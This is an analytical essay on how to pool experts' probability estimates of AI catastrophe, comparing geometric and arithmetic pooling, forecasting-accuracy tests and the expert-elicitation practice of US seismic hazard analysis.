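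Froolow surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey adapted Carlsmith's chain by dropping the step about whether the technology would arrive and adding one about whether people would deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe. Froolow changed answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%, because the log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite.

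The geometric means of odds for the six steps were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, and their product is 18.7%. Froolow considered this figure naive because it doesn't reflect how uncertain each step is. He instead used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate the number of alien civilizations. A program picks a random respondent's answer to the first step, then a random answer to the second step, probably from someone else, and so on. It multiplies the six answers and repeats this 5,000 times.

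A low draw shrinks the product, and no later draw can raise it, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth draw of 100% leaves that unchanged. About half of the 5,000 products were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and used the geometric mean of odds of the products, 1.6%, as the headline figure.

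The arithmetic mean of the same products is about 9.7%. Froolow also calculated a third set of results, in which the program keeps each respondent's six answers together.

| How the analyst combines the survey answers | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then pool | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Mix different respondents' answers at random, multiply, then pool | 1.6% | 9.7% |
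| Pool each step, then multiply | 18.7% | 9.7% |

The same 42 people's answers give results from 1.6% to 18.7%. The last two arithmetic means agree because, when the program draws each step independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. A critic pointed out that this figure therefore didn't need a simulation, and Froolow checked and got almost the same number.

The fall from 18.7% to 1.6%, which Froolow attributed to taking uncertainty seriously, depends on the pooling rule. Both figures use the geometric mean of odds, but the first calculation applies it to each step and the second applies it to the products. With the arithmetic mean, adding the uncertainty does not change the combined probability.

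Froolow's critics objected to both the mixing and the choice of mean. One critic used the example of the two forecasters who give every step 10% and 99% respectively. The critic argued that someone who is more optimistic about all six steps probably has a different view of the world, so an analyst should not treat the six answers as separate draws. If a forecaster turns out to be wrong about the first step, the analyst should also trust that person less on the later steps, which is the reasoning behind the conditional weights.

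Froolow agreed that this was the strongest argument against the method. The survey answers were more correlated than chance would produce, but most of the correlation involved the question of how hard alignment is. Froolow estimated that mixing might have cut the result by about half, and did not think that was fatal when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. The arithmetic means support that estimate, since keeping each person's answers together gives 17.3% instead of 9.7%. The geometric mean of odds changes less, from 2.3% to 1.6%.

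Other critics thought the arithmetic mean was the right summary for anyone betting on the outcome, much as Ord argues in defense of averaging. One critic proposed a bet that you win only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so it is 25% overall. If the bet pays $80 when you win and costs $20 when you lose, your expected gain is $5. The geometric mean of odds gives a 9% chance of winning, which would lead you to refuse the bet.

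The argument about alien civilizations does not apply to a one-time catastrophe. The average number of civilizations can be in the billions while there is still a 50% chance that there are none, so the average is a poor guide to whether we should expect to see any. But the average probability of a one-time catastrophe is the probability that it happens.

Froolow replied that a single number was the least important part of the essay. If a builder tells you that your house has either safe wiring, with a 1% chance of fire each year, or bad wiring, with a 50% chance, you should find out who did the wiring, and you could not see that from the average alone. This is a good reason to keep the whole distribution. Froolow's advice to spend more on finding out which kind of world we live in does not depend on the 1.6%.

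But the distribution may not describe possible worlds. One respondent could answer 50% because a future event is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and another because the problem is either very easy or very hard and they don't know which. Research could resolve the second person's uncertainty but not the first's, yet the survey recorded both answers as 50%. The 5,000 products come from randomly mixing respondents' answers, so their spread shows how much respondents disagree, not how much anyone could learn.

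The headline figure was also sensitive to a few low answers. At a reader's suggestion, Froolow removed the top and bottom 10% of answers to each question, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

### Asking for the total as well

Multiplying first has the practical advantage that reviewers don't all have to use the same steps. Soares gave only three figures (85% that the technology arrives, 95% that alignment is hard, and 95% that the rest follows), which multiply to 77%. Wallace gave no figure for the last step, and the anonymous computer scientist gave none for the third. An analyst who pools each step has to leave out all three reviewers, including the one with the highest estimate on the panel, but can keep them by pooling overall estimates instead.

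An expert's overall estimate can also show that they do not accept the chain. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 43.5%, but Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%. Replacing the nine reviewers' products with their stated totals raises the linear pool from 11.2% to 13.6%, almost entirely because of this difference. Kokotajlo and Soares both worried that long chains make a risk look too small. People may hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, or may forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened, and these small errors compound. Ten steps at 90% multiply to only 35%. Soares also thought that Carlsmith had the structure backwards, and that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right.

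When respondents to Froolow's survey were asked directly for the total probability, their pooled answer was 23.2%, while multiplying the pooled steps gave 18.7%. The gap was wider among self-described experts, whose pooled direct answer was 39.1%, compared with 29.6% from multiplying the steps. These gaps are small compared with the differences in the table of results from the same survey, so people's answers to the steps and to the total were fairly consistent as long as the analyst pooled both in the middle of the scale.

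One group of cyber risk modelers has defended splitting scenarios into steps against a reader who thought experts should estimate the total directly. Besides the usual reasons, the group found it easier to get experts to agree on narrow questions. But it was not sure that the benefits remain after the steps are multiplied. It would like to collect both kinds of estimate and check the multiplied result against the totals, but has lacked the time and the money to pay experts for the extra work.

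## What tests of accuracy show about the rules

On AI panels, the pooling rules can give results that differ by a factor of ten or more. Researchers can test which rule is most accurate by pooling old forecasts with each one and scoring the results against what happened. In most of these tests, the geometric mean of odds has done a little better than the linear pool. But the ranking depends on who made the forecasts, and the largest tests of human forecasters could not record probabilities between zero and 1%.

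### Geopolitical questions

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested pooling rules on forecasts by more than 1,300 people of 69 geopolitical events. The geometric mean of odds, extremized by a factor estimated from the data, had the best Brier score. The plain geometric mean of odds scored worse than this rule and some other complex methods, but better than the median and the linear pool.

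Sevilla at first suggested a factor of 2.5 as a rule of thumb based on these results, but later objected that Satopää and colleagues had chosen their factor in hindsight.

The result for the plain geometric mean does not have that problem, but Alex Mennen gave another reason for caution. Pooling log-odds usually gives more extreme results than averaging probabilities, and these forecasters were underconfident as a group. Any method that moved their pooled forecasts closer to 0 or 1 would have scored better, so the geometric mean may have beaten the linear pool only because its forecasts were more extreme.

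### Students and football fans

Seaver (1978) got different results in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, which tested ten groups of four people, mostly graduate students, on 100 general-knowledge questions. Each person chose one of two possible answers to each question and gave a probability of at least 50% that it was right, first alone and then, for most questions, again after hearing from the rest of the group. Higher scores are better on Seaver's scale, and answering 50% every time scores 0.500.

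| | Before interaction | After interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 0.494 | 0.541 |
| Linear pool | 0.562 | 0.577 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.570 | 0.557 |
| All four people's odds multiplied together | 0.495 | 0.449 |

The geometric mean was slightly more accurate than the other rule before the groups interacted and slightly less accurate afterwards, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

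Multiplying four people's odds together is the same as extremizing their geometric mean by a factor of 4, and it did badly. Seaver also tried factors from 1 to 10 on the first-round answers, and a factor of 1, which leaves the mean unchanged, scored best. He concluded that the group members had little independent information. They were probably also overconfident, since the average person scored worse than they would have by always answering 50%.

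Seaver's test could not have shown which of the two main rules is more accurate, because the probabilities all lay between about 5% and 95%. If four people answer 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the linear pool is 75% and the geometric mean of odds is 77%. Seaver had 1,000 pooled answers, but even if 77% were exactly right, a researcher would need about 7,000 questions like this one for the better rule's expected lead in Brier score to be twice its standard error.

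In Sevilla's simulations, the two rules typically differed by no more than 3 percentage points when most of the individual probabilities were between 10% and 90%. The difference could reach 18 points when the range was 0.7% to 99.2%.

The linear pool had its clearest success in forecasting American football games. Reeves and Pennock, in *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, used an online contest in which thousands of people gave probabilities for the games. For groups of every size, the linear pool beat the geometric mean of the probabilities and every power mean of the odds, a family that includes the geometric mean of odds. Averaging the odds did better only when Reeves and Pennock could identify the best players in advance and pool only their forecasts.

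The average player in the contest had a very negative score, which suggests overconfidence. When forecasters are overconfident, a pooling rule that gives more extreme results magnifies the error, while averaging hides some of it. The contest also used the quadratic scoring rule, which barely distinguishes between pooling rules when probabilities are near 0 or 1.

### The Metaculus comparison

A commenter posting as Simon M tested five pooling rules on 847 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. Simon M scored each rule twice, once with equal weights and once with Metaculus's own weights, which favor recent forecasts. Lower scores are better.

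| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts favored | Log, equal weights | Log, recent forecasts favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.128 | 0.114 | 0.409 | 0.368 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.370 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.430 | 0.386 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.438 | 0.392 |

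The choice of weights affected accuracy more than the choice of pooling rule. The linear pool came last in every column, but when it gave more weight to recent forecasts, it still beat every rule that used equal weights. Metaculus's own prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with better records, scored best, at 0.110 and 0.359. However, that result came from only 722 of the questions, and Simon M later noted that the prediction had begun to underperform.

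A panel on AI risk could not gain much from favoring recent forecasts, because its members usually answer at about the same time. Weighting members by their track records would require seed questions, which are hard to find for AI catastrophes.

In Simon M's tests, the geometric mean of odds beat the linear pool on both the Brier score and the log score. This does not contradict Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem, which pairs the Brier score with the linear pool, because the theorem concerns the worst case and the tests measured average performance.

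The success of the geometric mean of probabilities was surprising because its result depends on whether a question asks if something will happen or if it won't. Simon M suggested that Metaculus users overestimate the chance of interesting events, which would favor this rule because it always gives a lower probability than the geometric mean of odds. Sevilla tested this by reversing about 860 questions, so that every "yes" became a "no". The geometric mean of probabilities then did much worse, while the other rules did the same as before. When Sevilla later reran the original test, the geometric mean of probabilities no longer beat the geometric mean of odds, and he stopped recommending it.

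Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) compared many pooling methods on geopolitical forecasting tournaments and divided the gains in accuracy into those from less bias, less noise and more information. The geometric mean of probabilities did well on Metaculus because it offset a bias of that site's users. Detecting that bias took hundreds of resolved questions, and an analyst has no such record for a panel on AI catastrophe.

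### The dispute over extremizing

On Metaculus, the factor of 2.5 from the geopolitical data barely changed the Brier score and made the log score clearly worse, because it made wrong forecasts much more confident. For example, it turns a forecast of 10% into 0.4%, which raises the log penalty from 2.3 to 5.5 if the event happens.

At Eric Neyman's suggestion, Sevilla then tried a factor of 1.5 on recent questions, and the extremized forecast performed best. He said this restored his confidence in extremizing, but he also concluded that recommending a fixed factor for every group had been silly.

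Simon M was not persuaded, because by the site's own measure Metaculus forecasters had been 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% underconfident since then. Extremizing would have helped in the past, but Simon M thought it foolhardy to assume that the underconfidence would continue. Simon M added that, unless forecasts are perfectly calibrated, someone who knows the answers can always find an extremizing factor that improves them.

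Sevilla replied that a community's confidence should change slowly, and he put the chance that the best factor for the last 100 questions would also work for the next 100 at about 70%. Simon M tested the method on past data, repeatedly choosing the best factor for the previous 100 questions and applying it to later ones. Over about 200 questions, the extremized forecasts did slightly better than the plain geometric mean of odds and the median, but the difference was too small to support Sevilla's 70% estimate.

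They also disagreed about how much independent information the forecasters had. Simon M thought extremizing made more sense when people could not see each other's forecasts, but Metaculus users can see them. The same objection applies to Delphi panels.

Sevilla used the same data to test Mennen's suggestion that the geometric mean of odds scores better only because it is more extreme. He extremized both the geometric mean and the linear pool by factors from 1 to 3, in steps of 0.05, and compared the best version of each. Their Brier scores were identical, but the geometric mean had a better log score. Mennen therefore seems to be right about the Brier score. The remaining advantage in the log score would come from the more extreme forecasts. Sevilla acknowledged, however, that he had chosen both factors in hindsight.

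The differences in accuracy between the rules also shrank as the forecasters improved. On the 330 most recent questions in a later comparison, the Brier scores were 0.090 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.091 for the median and 0.094 for the linear pool.

### Tests on language models

Most tests from 2025 and 2026 pool forecasts by language models. On the 1,610 questions that Alur and colleagues used, a single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182. Pooling ten forecasts lowered this to 0.1140 with the mean, 0.1138 with the median, and 0.1142 with a mean that left out the highest and lowest forecasts. The choice between these rules changed the score by about a tenth as much as pooling did. A small difference is expected, since ten runs of the same system differ much less than ten experts with different views of the world.

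*Two Heads Are Better Than One* covers a more varied set of 70 forecasters, each a language model with a particular prompt and access to information. The researchers sorted them into 16 groups and tested whether a pair of weaker forecasters could match the best one in each group. When forecasts were combined by linear pooling with learned weights, a pair did so in 11 groups and came within 5% of the best forecaster's Brier score in all 16. Adding more models did not reliably help. The same paper describes a 2026 study by Douven of fifteen language models, in which logistic regression and neural networks trained to combine forecasts beat the classical pooling rules.

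These methods need resolved questions to learn from, so they could help an analyst pool forecasts about next month's economic data but not about an AI catastrophe.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports better results from averaging log-odds over repeated runs of a model than from averaging probabilities. One reason is that the system records a failed run as a forecast of 50%, which has log-odds of zero, and this is unrelated to how evidence combines. If four runs answer 95% and one fails, the average probability falls by 9 percentage points, while the geometric mean of odds, which is equivalent to averaging log-odds, falls by only 4. The effect would be much larger for a rare event. If four runs answered 0.1% and one failed, the average probability would be about 10%, and the geometric mean of odds would give 0.4%.

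Some tests of language models score only whether the pooled answer falls on the correct side of 50%. Tammet and colleagues point out that this can hide large differences between rules. For their example of 30% and 80%, the average, the geometric mean of odds and the product of the odds give results from 55% to 63%, so all three count as "yes". On the five-expert panel, every rule would count as "no", even though some of their results differ by a factor of 1,000.

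### Probabilities too low to test

The largest tests of human forecasters also used scales that removed most of the disagreement that matters for AI catastrophes. Forecasters in the geopolitical project gave probabilities to two decimal places, according to *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), so someone who believed 0.1% had to enter 0% or 1%. Simon M's program treated Metaculus forecasts as whole percentages from 1% to 99%. On that scale, as in the earlier example of a 1% floor, the five-expert panel's geometric mean of odds would be 1.6% and its linear pool 2.8%, so the ratio between them would shrink from 22 to less than 2.

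One reader suggested repeating the Metaculus test on questions where forecasters disagreed widely, because the choice of rule matters most there. That would be more informative than an average over all questions, but it would not remove the limits of the scale.

A finer scale would not be enough if researchers kept using the Brier score. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.1%. The table shows how much each wrong forecast adds to the expected penalty, compared with forecasting 0.1%.

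| Forecast | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% (linear pool of the five-expert panel) | 0.00045 | 0.018 |
| 1% | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |
| 0.01% | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |
| 0.0033% (geometric mean of odds, extremized by 1.5) | 0.0000009 | 0.0025 |

If an event's true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% is ten times too high but worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.00008. The Brier scores of the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds on Metaculus differed by 0.006, about 75 times as much. If a test mixed rare events with ordinary questions, random variation on the ordinary ones would hide the smaller difference.

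The Brier score also gives a forecast that is ten times too high 100 times the penalty of one that is ten times too low. A researcher who used it to choose an extremizing factor for rare events would therefore see almost no penalty for pushing the forecasts much too close to zero. The log score is less lopsided, with a penalty about five times as large for the forecast that is too high.

Any accuracy score requires enough observed outcomes. If forecasters correctly give an event a probability p on each of n independent questions, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it never happens, researchers can reject p as too high at the usual 5% level once this chance falls below 5%, which takes about 3/p questions when p is small.

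| Pooled probability | Questions without a single event needed to reject it as too high |
|---|---|
| 2.2% | about 130 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

Showing that a probability is too low takes fewer questions, but some of the events have to happen. Two events in 3,000 questions would be enough to reject a forecast of 0.01%, because the chance of seeing at least two would be about 4% if the forecast were right. If the true probability is 0.1%, the chance of seeing at least two is about 80%.

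Asking every year whether AI has caused a catastrophe would take 300 years to produce 300 answers. Those answers would not be comparable, because AI systems would change, and they would not be independent if the same unsolved problem caused the risk each year. An analyst could get answers faster by asking about many kinds of catastrophe at once, but these might also share a cause. For human extinction, nobody would be left to record a "yes", so people could only score forecasts on questions that resolved "no".

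Researchers could collect thousands of questions about rare events that happen regularly somewhere, such as accidents on particular flights or failures of a particular machine part. These questions would test the rules at low probabilities more fairly than anything on Metaculus. But experts on such events can consult the same long records, so they would rarely disagree by a factor of 10,000, and the rules would give nearly the same result. To distinguish the rules, a test would need questions on which experts disagree as widely as they do about AI, and such disagreement is most common where there are few outcomes to check.

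## How seismic risk analysis handled the same problem

Earthquake scientists faced the same problem in the 1980s, when US regulators needed figures for very rare events and experts' estimates were far apart. Nuclear plants have to withstand strong earthquakes, but these are so rare in the eastern United States that scientists disagree about their causes and frequency. Two large studies based on expert judgment produced such different average results that the government and the nuclear industry jointly paid for new rules on using experts.

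A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. Suppose a zone produces an earthquake above magnitude 6 once every 1,000 years on average, and such an earthquake has a 2% chance of shaking the site harder than 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity). The zone then adds 0.001 × 0.02, or 20 in a million, to the yearly probability. Analysts repeat this for every zone, magnitude and distance, and add up the results. Some experts estimate how often earthquakes happen, and others estimate how strongly the ground will shake.

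### Two studies with different averages

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory carried out one study, covering 69 nuclear plant sites, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Livermore paired the input of each of 11 experts on earthquake rates with that of each of 5 experts on ground motion (Sobel, 1994, *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*). The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), working for the nuclear industry, used six teams of earth scientists for the earthquake rates. Its own analysts chose and weighted three ground-motion models.

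Both studies appeared in 1989. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the two studies' mean results differed significantly at most eastern sites, while their medians were much closer. Later comparisons never fully explained the gap.

One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts reportedly contributed heavily to its high mean. Budnitz and colleagues warn, without naming studies or experts, that one indefensibly high estimate has swamped all the others in some studies, producing a figure that not even the outlying expert would consider representative. Suppose four experts' models imply a yearly probability of 10 in a million and the fifth's implies 1,000 in a million. The median is 10 in a million, but the mean is 208 in a million, because an equal-weight linear pool of five estimates can't fall below a fifth of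 the highest one, which here is 200 in a million.

### How Livermore's estimates fell

Livermore interviewed its experts again in 1992 and 1993 and revised the figures. Part of the problem had been the questions. Seismologists describe earthquake rates with the formula

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

where N is the number of earthquakes expected at magnitude m. In the 1980s, Livermore had asked each expert for a and b, with a range of uncertainty for each. Suppose an expert thinks a is between 2.5 and 3.5 and b is between 0.8 and 1.0. Combining the high a with the low b gives about 250 times as many magnitude 7 earthquakes as combining the low a with the high b. But an expert who knows roughly how many small earthquakes happen would pair a high a with a high b, and the two ends of the range would then differ by a factor of only 2.5. Treating linked answers as separate can distort an AI risk model in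 the same way.

In the new interviews, Livermore asked directly for the number of earthquakes at two magnitudes and showed the experts curves based on historical records. The experts' preferred values hardly changed, but their uncertainty shrank at every magnitude. Sobel reports that the new earthquake rates alone cut the mean hazard about fivefold at 0.2 g. A narrower spread can lower the mean this much without moving the median. If estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, reducing the standard deviation from 1 order of magnitude to 0.63 cuts the mean fivefold.

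New ground-motion estimates cut the mean by a further factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site. Together, the changes reduced the mean by a factor of 5 to 30. Livermore also got the same hazard estimates whether it merged the ground-motion experts' answers first or ran the calculation separately for each expert. This is expected because pairing every earthquake-rate expert with every ground-motion expert removes the correlation that makes the order of pooling matter.

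The revised mean was still well above the median, especially for strong shaking. These are Livermore's revised figures for the Arkansas plant, in chances per million per year:

| Shaking exceeds | 15th percentile | Median | Mean | 85th percentile | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 g | 78 | 540 | 1,273 | 2,010 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 g | 1.4 | 16.5 | 73 | 114 | 4.4 |
| 1 g | 0.0026 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 10 |

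If a regulator capped the yearly probability of shaking above 1 g at one in a million, the site would meet the limit using the median estimate but not the mean. As on most AI panels, the low estimates extend further from the median than the high ones.

The revision narrowed the gap with EPRI, but a later Livermore report, *Comparison of the PSHA results*, still describes the differences as substantial.

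### The 1997 guidance

The commission, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee in 1993. Its seven members, chaired by Budnitz, decided not to work out which study was right. They concluded that such studies differ mostly because of how analysts collect and combine judgments, rather than because of the earth science.

The committee wanted one person or team, the technical integrator, to take responsibility for the combined estimate. The integrator has to understand the competing models, question the scientists behind them and defend the final distribution, not just feed other people's numbers into a formula. The amount of work depends on how important and disputed the question is.

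| Level of study | What the integrator does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reviews and weights published models |
| 2 | Also contacts the scientists who support them |
| 3 | Also brings those scientists together to debate |
| 4 | Leads a panel of experts who each evaluate all the models |

At level 4, the committee separates proponents, who argue for a model, from evaluators, who judge how much support each model deserves. The same scientist can do both jobs at different times, but an evaluator who backs one model and ignores the rest may have to leave the panel.

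The goal at every level is to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of views that the informed technical community would hold. On a level 4 panel, each expert first gives a personal estimate with its uncertainty, then, after more discussion, estimates what the whole community would say if everyone had seen the same evidence and heard the same arguments. An expert can therefore defend a low estimate while acknowledging that most colleagues would give a higher one. In the committee's trial workshops, experts found it much easier to agree on the range of views than on the science.

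Equal weights are the outcome the committee hopes for, but it sets three conditions:

- The experts are equally credible.
- They depend on shared data and models to the same degree. If two of five experts rely on one model and the others each use their own, equal weights count that model twice.
- The panel is an unbiased sample of the wider community.

The third condition lets the integrator deal with outliers. Budnitz and colleagues describe an expert who assigned a 100% probability to earthquakes of the highest intensity throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weights would give that opinion a fifth of the total weight. If only one specialist in a hundred would agree, the integrator can reduce the weight to 1/100. In the example with estimates of 10 and 1,000 in a million, this lowers the mean from 208 to about 20 in a million.

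This remedy keeps the linear pool and changes the weights. The committee defines an outlier as an expert who is far from the others and cannot support the estimate with data or reasoning, and the expert gets a chance to defend it. Even so, the smaller weight reflects how common an opinion is, which may differ from its chance of being right. Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by their performance in tests. Ouchi (2004), in *A Literature Review on the Use of Expert Opinion*, reports that Cooke objected to the simple averaging in a 1989 commission study of reactor accidents, which made no attempt to judge the quality of the experts' estimates.

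The committee's approach also leads integrators to scrutinize high estimates more than low ones. The committee advises them not to spend time reducing the weight of an unusually low estimate, because this would barely change the mean. That saves effort, but a panel that removes only unsupported high estimates will tend to lower its average.

Between 2008 and 2011, a level 3 study produced a new regional model of earthquake sources for the central and eastern United States. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* says the model's developers expected it to give higher probabilities for a given level of shaking than earlier models did.

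### Mean or median

The committee left the choice between mean and median to the sponsors of each study. It warned that unlikely high values can dominate a mean. In one of its examples, an analyst gives a 40% probability to a rate of one event in 100 years and 60% to a rate of one in 1,000 years. The mean rate is 0.46% a year, more than four times the likelier rate of 0.1%. The committee advised analysts to show decision makers both rates and their probabilities.

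US regulators have used both summaries. For new plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at first set a median yearly probability of one in 100,000 for shaking stronger than a plant's design allows for, a figure it derived from 29 existing sites. Using the median made sense when the Livermore and EPRI means disagreed, but it did not keep the figure stable. By 2004, preliminary results put the figure for the same sites at 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because of newer ground-motion models.

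The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since moved to mean curves. It used three sets of them to estimate the risk of reactor damage at existing plants: EPRI's from 1989, Livermore's from 1994 and a 2008 set based on work by the US Geological Survey. Its 2007 guidance for new plants also uses mean curves.

The commission had explained its preference for means in a 1986 policy statement on safety goals, saying that mean estimates are customary in cost-benefit analysis and correct for comparing risks of death, but that analysts still need to understand the uncertainty. The expected number of deaths from a rare accident depends on the mean probability, and the median leaves out much of the risk implied by the higher estimates. Toby Ord defends averaging for similar reasons. A regulator who uses the mean must be able to defend the highest estimates, and the 1997 guidance gives a procedure for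 checking them.

### What carries over to AI

Much of the procedure would work for an AI risk model. A modeler could name an integrator, question the highest estimates before pooling, ask experts for the wider community's views as well as their own, and publish the mean alongside the median and percentiles. In the AI pilot by Murray and colleagues, discussion quickly resolved one expert's outlying answer, which is a reason to hold discussion before pooling.

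Seismologists can also check parts of their models against evidence that AI experts lack. Livermore compared its experts' answers with 30 to 40 years of instrument records, which show how often small earthquakes happen, and about 300 years of historical records, which are more useful for large ones. If b is 0.9 in the formula for earthquake rates, each additional unit of magnitude makes earthquakes about eight times rarer, so a count of small earthquakes helps to estimate the rate of large ones. Experts can still disagree about the largest earthquake a zone can produce and whether the formula holds near that limit.

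Some steps in AI misuse scenarios have similar records, such as the number of ransomware attacks. But there is no established formula connecting minor AI incidents to catastrophes, and the record goes out of date as AI systems change. The committee hoped that a seismic hazard estimate would stay valid for five to ten years, whereas an estimate for an AI system might be out of date before the next model is released.

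The wider community is also harder to define for AI. It could mean AI researchers, security specialists, skilled forecasters or some mixture, and these groups give different answers. The committee's treatment of outliers would not resolve these differences, because the people most worried about AI are more than a few isolated experts and have detailed arguments. An integrator might treat the final medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's project, 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptics, as the community's two views. The mean would then be about 10% if half the community held each view, and about 2.1% if a tenth held the concerned view.
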